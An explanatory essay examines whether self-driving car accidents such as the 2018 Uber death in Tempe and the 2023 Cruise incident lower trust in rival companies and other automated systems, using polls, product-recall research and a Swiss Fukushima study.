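On 18 March 2018, a self-driving SUV that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking with a bicycle. In surveys by AAA, the US motoring association, the share of drivers who would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% after the crash (*American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips*, 2018).

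It's hard to say how much of the 10-point rise in fear after Tempe came from the crash, because fear had already changed by more than that before it. Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, reports that 78% were afraid in early 2017. That figure fell by 15 points within a year, and the rise after Tempe reversed only part of the drop.

Two polls taken closer together give stronger evidence. Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018) compares 2,201 adults surveyed on 11–16 January with 2,202 surveyed between 29 March and 1 April. The share who thought self-driving cars were less safe than human drivers rose from 36% to 50%, and the share who thought they were safer fell from 33% to 27%. With samples this large, chance would rarely produce a change of more than about 3 points.

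Only 60% of the people in the second poll had heard anything about the Uber crash. If only those people changed their minds, the 14-point rise overall would mean a rise of about 23 points among them. But a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, had also crashed on 23 March and killed its driver. Because 40% had heard about that crash, we can't separate the effects of the two crashes using this poll.

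The poll also cannot separate opinions of Uber's cars from opinions of other companies' cars. Someone who lost trust only in Uber could still say that self-driving cars are less safe, since that group includes Uber's. The inclusion/exclusion model even predicts that opinion of the group will fall while other individual members look better. The poll shows that a crash can damage opinion of self-driving cars in general, but not whether opinion of another company's cars fell or rose.

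The effect on the category seems to have lasted. AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey* reports that 71% were still afraid in early 2019, about a year after Herzberg's death. A passing mood would not have lasted that long, although news of further crashes could have sustained the fear.

An earlier death, that of a Tesla driver using Autopilot in May 2016, had less effect. The news broke on 30 June. Fortune (2016) reports that interest in self-driving was about 3 points lower in a mid-July survey of more than 1,500 Americans than in a similar survey six weeks before. If the first survey was about as large, a change of 3 points could easily be due to chance.

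### Blaming Uber or blaming the technology

Pittsburgh is the best place to look for a difference between companies, because several were testing self-driving cars there. BikePGH, a local cycling group, surveyed people in 2017 and again after the Tempe crash about sharing the road with these cars. In *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019), about 60% of the 795 respondents said Herzberg's death had not changed their opinion, 37% said it had made them more negative, and nearly 3% said it had made them more positive.

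In their written answers, many people blamed Uber but still had faith in the technology. One had a much lower opinion of Uber's cars but added, "I don't think their practices apply to all companies AV". Others became suspicious of the whole industry's motives, so their distrust spread to Uber's competitors. BikePGH did not publish a count of either group.

Respondents in the second survey felt slightly safer around self-driving cars than those in the first, even though over a third said the death had made them more negative. Experience may have outweighed the news, since the share who had cycled alongside a self-driving car rose from 35% to 53%, and most described these encounters as unremarkable. After March 2018, most encounters were with Argo AI's cars because Uber had suspended its tests, so people may have been learning that a different company's cars behaved well.

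It's also possible that different people answered the two surveys. BikePGH recruited respondents through its website, its mailing list and news articles, and nearly half were members. The 2017 survey had 1,119 respondents, and anyone who had given up on the subject could have skipped the second one. People are also poor judges of how much their opinions have changed. Asking the same people to rate Uber and Argo separately, before and after the crash, would have answered the question.

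### San Francisco after Cruise

In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, while Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept operating.

Fear of self-driving vehicles didn't rise nationally. *AAA Survey Finds Drivers Don't Trust Self-Driving Vehicles* (Hope, 2024) gives AAA's figures for 2023 and 2024, and *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma) gives those for 2025. In the table, the 2023 figure for trust and the 2025 figure for "unsure" are 100% minus the other answers.

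| AAA survey | Afraid | Unsure | Would trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2018 | 73% | 7% | 20% |
| 2023, before the Cruise accident | 68% | 23% | 9% |
| 2024, after the accident | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| 2025 | about 60% | about 27% | 13% |

Fear had risen sharply between 2022 and 2023, before the accident, so it may have had little room to rise further. An annual survey could also miss a fall in trust that lasted only a few weeks. The results also depend on whether we look at fear or trust. From 2018 to 2024, fear fell by 7 points, but trust fell by 11 because many more people were unsure.

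In San Francisco itself, support for self-driving taxis rose. *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), by the local political group GrowSF, reports two polls that asked voters how strongly they supported or opposed letting "fully autonomous, driverless vehicles" carry passengers on the city's streets. In September 2023, just before the accident, 44% were in favour and 51% against. In July 2025, 67% of 802 voters were in favour and 29% against.

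This has more ordinary explanations than a contrast effect, in which Cruise's failure made Waymo look good. Nearly two years passed between the polls, so support could have collapsed in October 2023 and recovered long before the next poll. Waymo's cars also became a common sight, and people could see for themselves how they drove.

Cruise's departure may have raised support for driverless taxis even if nobody changed their mind about Waymo. Suppose a voter would rate Waymo's cars 70 out of 100 and Cruise's 30. While both are on the road, the voter might rate driverless taxis in general at 50. After Cruise leaves, the same voter would rate them at 70, because Cruise's lower score no longer counts toward the average.

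GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) attributes some of the earlier scepticism to high-profile incidents, "particularly with Cruise". If those incidents had already lowered support for all driverless taxis by the September 2023 baseline, part of the later rise was that carry-over wearing off.

GrowSF also asked the 539 supporters for their reasons. The most common was that the cars are safer than human drivers (30%), and 16% said they are safer than ride-shares. None of the five reasons GrowSF lists is a comparison with Cruise. People can't always name what influenced them, but these answers suggest that San Franciscans were comparing the cars with human drivers.

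### Robotaxi trouble in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left hundreds of Waymo taxis stuck at intersections because they couldn't cope without traffic lights. In 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles after one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and ended up in a creek. Mass Transit describes both incidents in an article from the San Francisco Chronicle. In the Chronicle's 2026 poll of 1,077 registered voters, 42% considered self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings.

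The Chronicle and GrowSF asked different questions, so the 42% doesn't mean that support fell from 67%. Among people who took a side, about 70% were favourable in both polls. The comparison is rough, because people with mixed feelings might have split differently if GrowSF had questioned them.

National enthusiasm seems to have grown over the same winter. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), 26% among 1,109 US adults polled in March 2025 were very or somewhat enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars. YouGov found 25% among 1,164 adults that September, and its *Driverless Cars* (2026) shows 32% among 1,112 adults in early May 2026. The 7-point rise from September is larger than sampling error would usually produce. Stranded taxis are much less serious than a death, though, so enthusiasm might still fall after a fatal accident.

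Reported trust can vary more with a survey question's wording than it does after an accident. J.D. Power, a market research firm, reported in 2026 that 54% of consumers had high trust in self-driving vehicles for jobs such as picking up food, compared with 31% for transporting children. This 23-point gap is larger than either change measured after the Tempe crash.

Usage data wouldn't settle whether trust spilled over from one system to another. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports that 71% would be not too or not at all comfortable riding in one, so ridership mostly reflects a small and unusual minority. The number of rides also depends on how many cars a company has and where it may operate. People may also use a service more while thinking less of it. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that the public's impression of Waymo declined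 in 2026 while people's willingness to consider the service grew.

### When a recall hurts the competition

Economists and marketing researchers have studied rivals much more directly, using sales after product recalls. Sales combine two effects that can point in opposite directions:

change in a rival's sales = customers gained from the recalled brand − customers lost because they distrust the whole category

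A rival's sales can rise after a recall even if nobody trusts the rival more, so a sales increase alone doesn't show a contrast effect. Suppose a recall drives 40 customers away from one brand, and 25 of them go to a rival. Meanwhile, 10 of the rival's own customers lose trust in it and stop buying that kind of product. The rival gains 15 customers overall, but the 25 new ones may have switched only because they still needed the product and their first choice was no longer an option.

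A fall in a rival's sales is therefore better evidence of carry-over than a rise is of contrast. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, found such a fall after a wave of US toy recalls in 2007, many of them for lead paint. Manufacturers with no recalls had Christmas sales of infant and preschool toys about 25% lower than in earlier years. The recession that began in the US that December may explain part of the drop. But sales fell more for the types of toy involved in recalls than for other types, which a general slump wouldn't obviously cause.

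The losses spread across toys of the same type. When a manufacturer recalled one type, its other types did not suffer disproportionately. This is the opposite of what trust transfer theory predicts, but it fits category learning well, since parents who hear about lead in several companies' preschool toys have reason to suspect a problem common to preschool toys. A recall sometimes lowered and sometimes raised demand for other toys sold under the same character or brand name, depending on the toys.

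In *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media*, Borah and Tellis (2016) tracked what people wrote online about 48 car models from four brands during a series of recalls. Complaints about one model predicted later complaints about another, both within a brand and between rival brands' models in the same market segment. The effect was strongest between brands from the same country, and it was stronger from a dominant brand to a weaker one than in the other direction. Online chatter made the recalls' harm to sales about 4.5 times as large.

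Advertisements apologising for a recall hurt both the recalled brand and its rivals, perhaps because they reminded people of the problem. All field evidence combines the effect of a defect with the effects of what followed, because the company responds while reporters are covering the failure and regulators are deciding what to do. Complaints can also spread to other cars because journalists start looking for similar faults in them, and some of those faults will be real.

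These studies suggest that a failure is likely to reduce trust in other products when they seem to share its cause. A rival is more likely to benefit when the fault looks specific to one company, or when buyers see the two designs as opposites, as in the rival case of category learning. A driverless taxi crash caused by one company's careless testing should therefore harm competitors less than one that people blame on cameras or AI in general. No published study appears to have tested this with recalls of self-driving cars.

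### Fukushima and Swiss reactors

*How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Visschers and Siegrist, 2013) examined how the Fukushima accident of March 2011 affected Swiss opinion of nuclear power. The study surveyed 790 people in Switzerland five months before the accident and again directly after it. Acceptance of nuclear power stations and trust both fell, and people saw greater risks and smaller benefits.

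The same people answered twice, so a change in who responded can't explain the fall, as it might in Pittsburgh. Trust in nuclear power before the accident still strongly predicted trust afterwards.

The effect of Fukushima carried over to nuclear plants on another continent, but the plants share a technology and a well-known name. The Swiss government also suspended its approval process for new reactors within days, which may have led people to think the danger applied to them. The study measured views of nuclear power stations, so it can't show whether people also came to distrust chemical works or driverless trains. Fukushima is an imperfect example of a failed autonomous system, because a tsunami knocked out the plant's power and cooling.

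### Cars, trains and financial advice

No field study appears to have measured spillover between different kinds of autonomous system. The closest evidence comes from surveys that cover several kinds and happened to be conducted both before and after some accidents.

Gallup (2026) compared Americans' views of AI in 2023 and 2026. The share who thought AI was worse than people at driving a car fell by 7 points, and the share who thought it was worse at giving financial advice fell by 6. The similar changes for two very different jobs could be carry-over from good experiences, but AI also got better at many things in those years, and people may have noticed each improvement separately.

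AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) uses annual surveys of about 2,000 drivers, who rated how comfortable they would be with full automation in various kinds of transport. Comfort with automated subways and trains rose over the period, while comfort with automated robotaxis, buses and privately owned cars fell. Both trends were statistically significant.

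The Foundation suggests that news of robotaxis passing stopped school buses and driving through police scenes may have shaped opinion. If so, the distrust seems to have spread to other road vehicles but not to trains. People might group machines by where they operate, which would put assembly-line machines in a very different group from robotaxis. Trains may also have looked safer by comparison with robotaxis, especially since people rated all the modes in the same question. But the surveys aren't tied to any one accident, and comfort with trains could have risen for unrelated reasons.

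The Foundation may already have the data to compare how individual drivers' comfort with robotaxis and trains changed. It identified 316 drivers who answered equivalent questions in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025, and used their answers to study which level of automation people wanted in a car. If the drivers who lost the most comfort with robotaxis also lost comfort with trains, that would suggest carry-over, while a gain in comfort with trains would suggest contrast. Neither result would prove that robotaxi failures were the cause. A growing dislike of technology in general, for example, could also reduce comfort with both.
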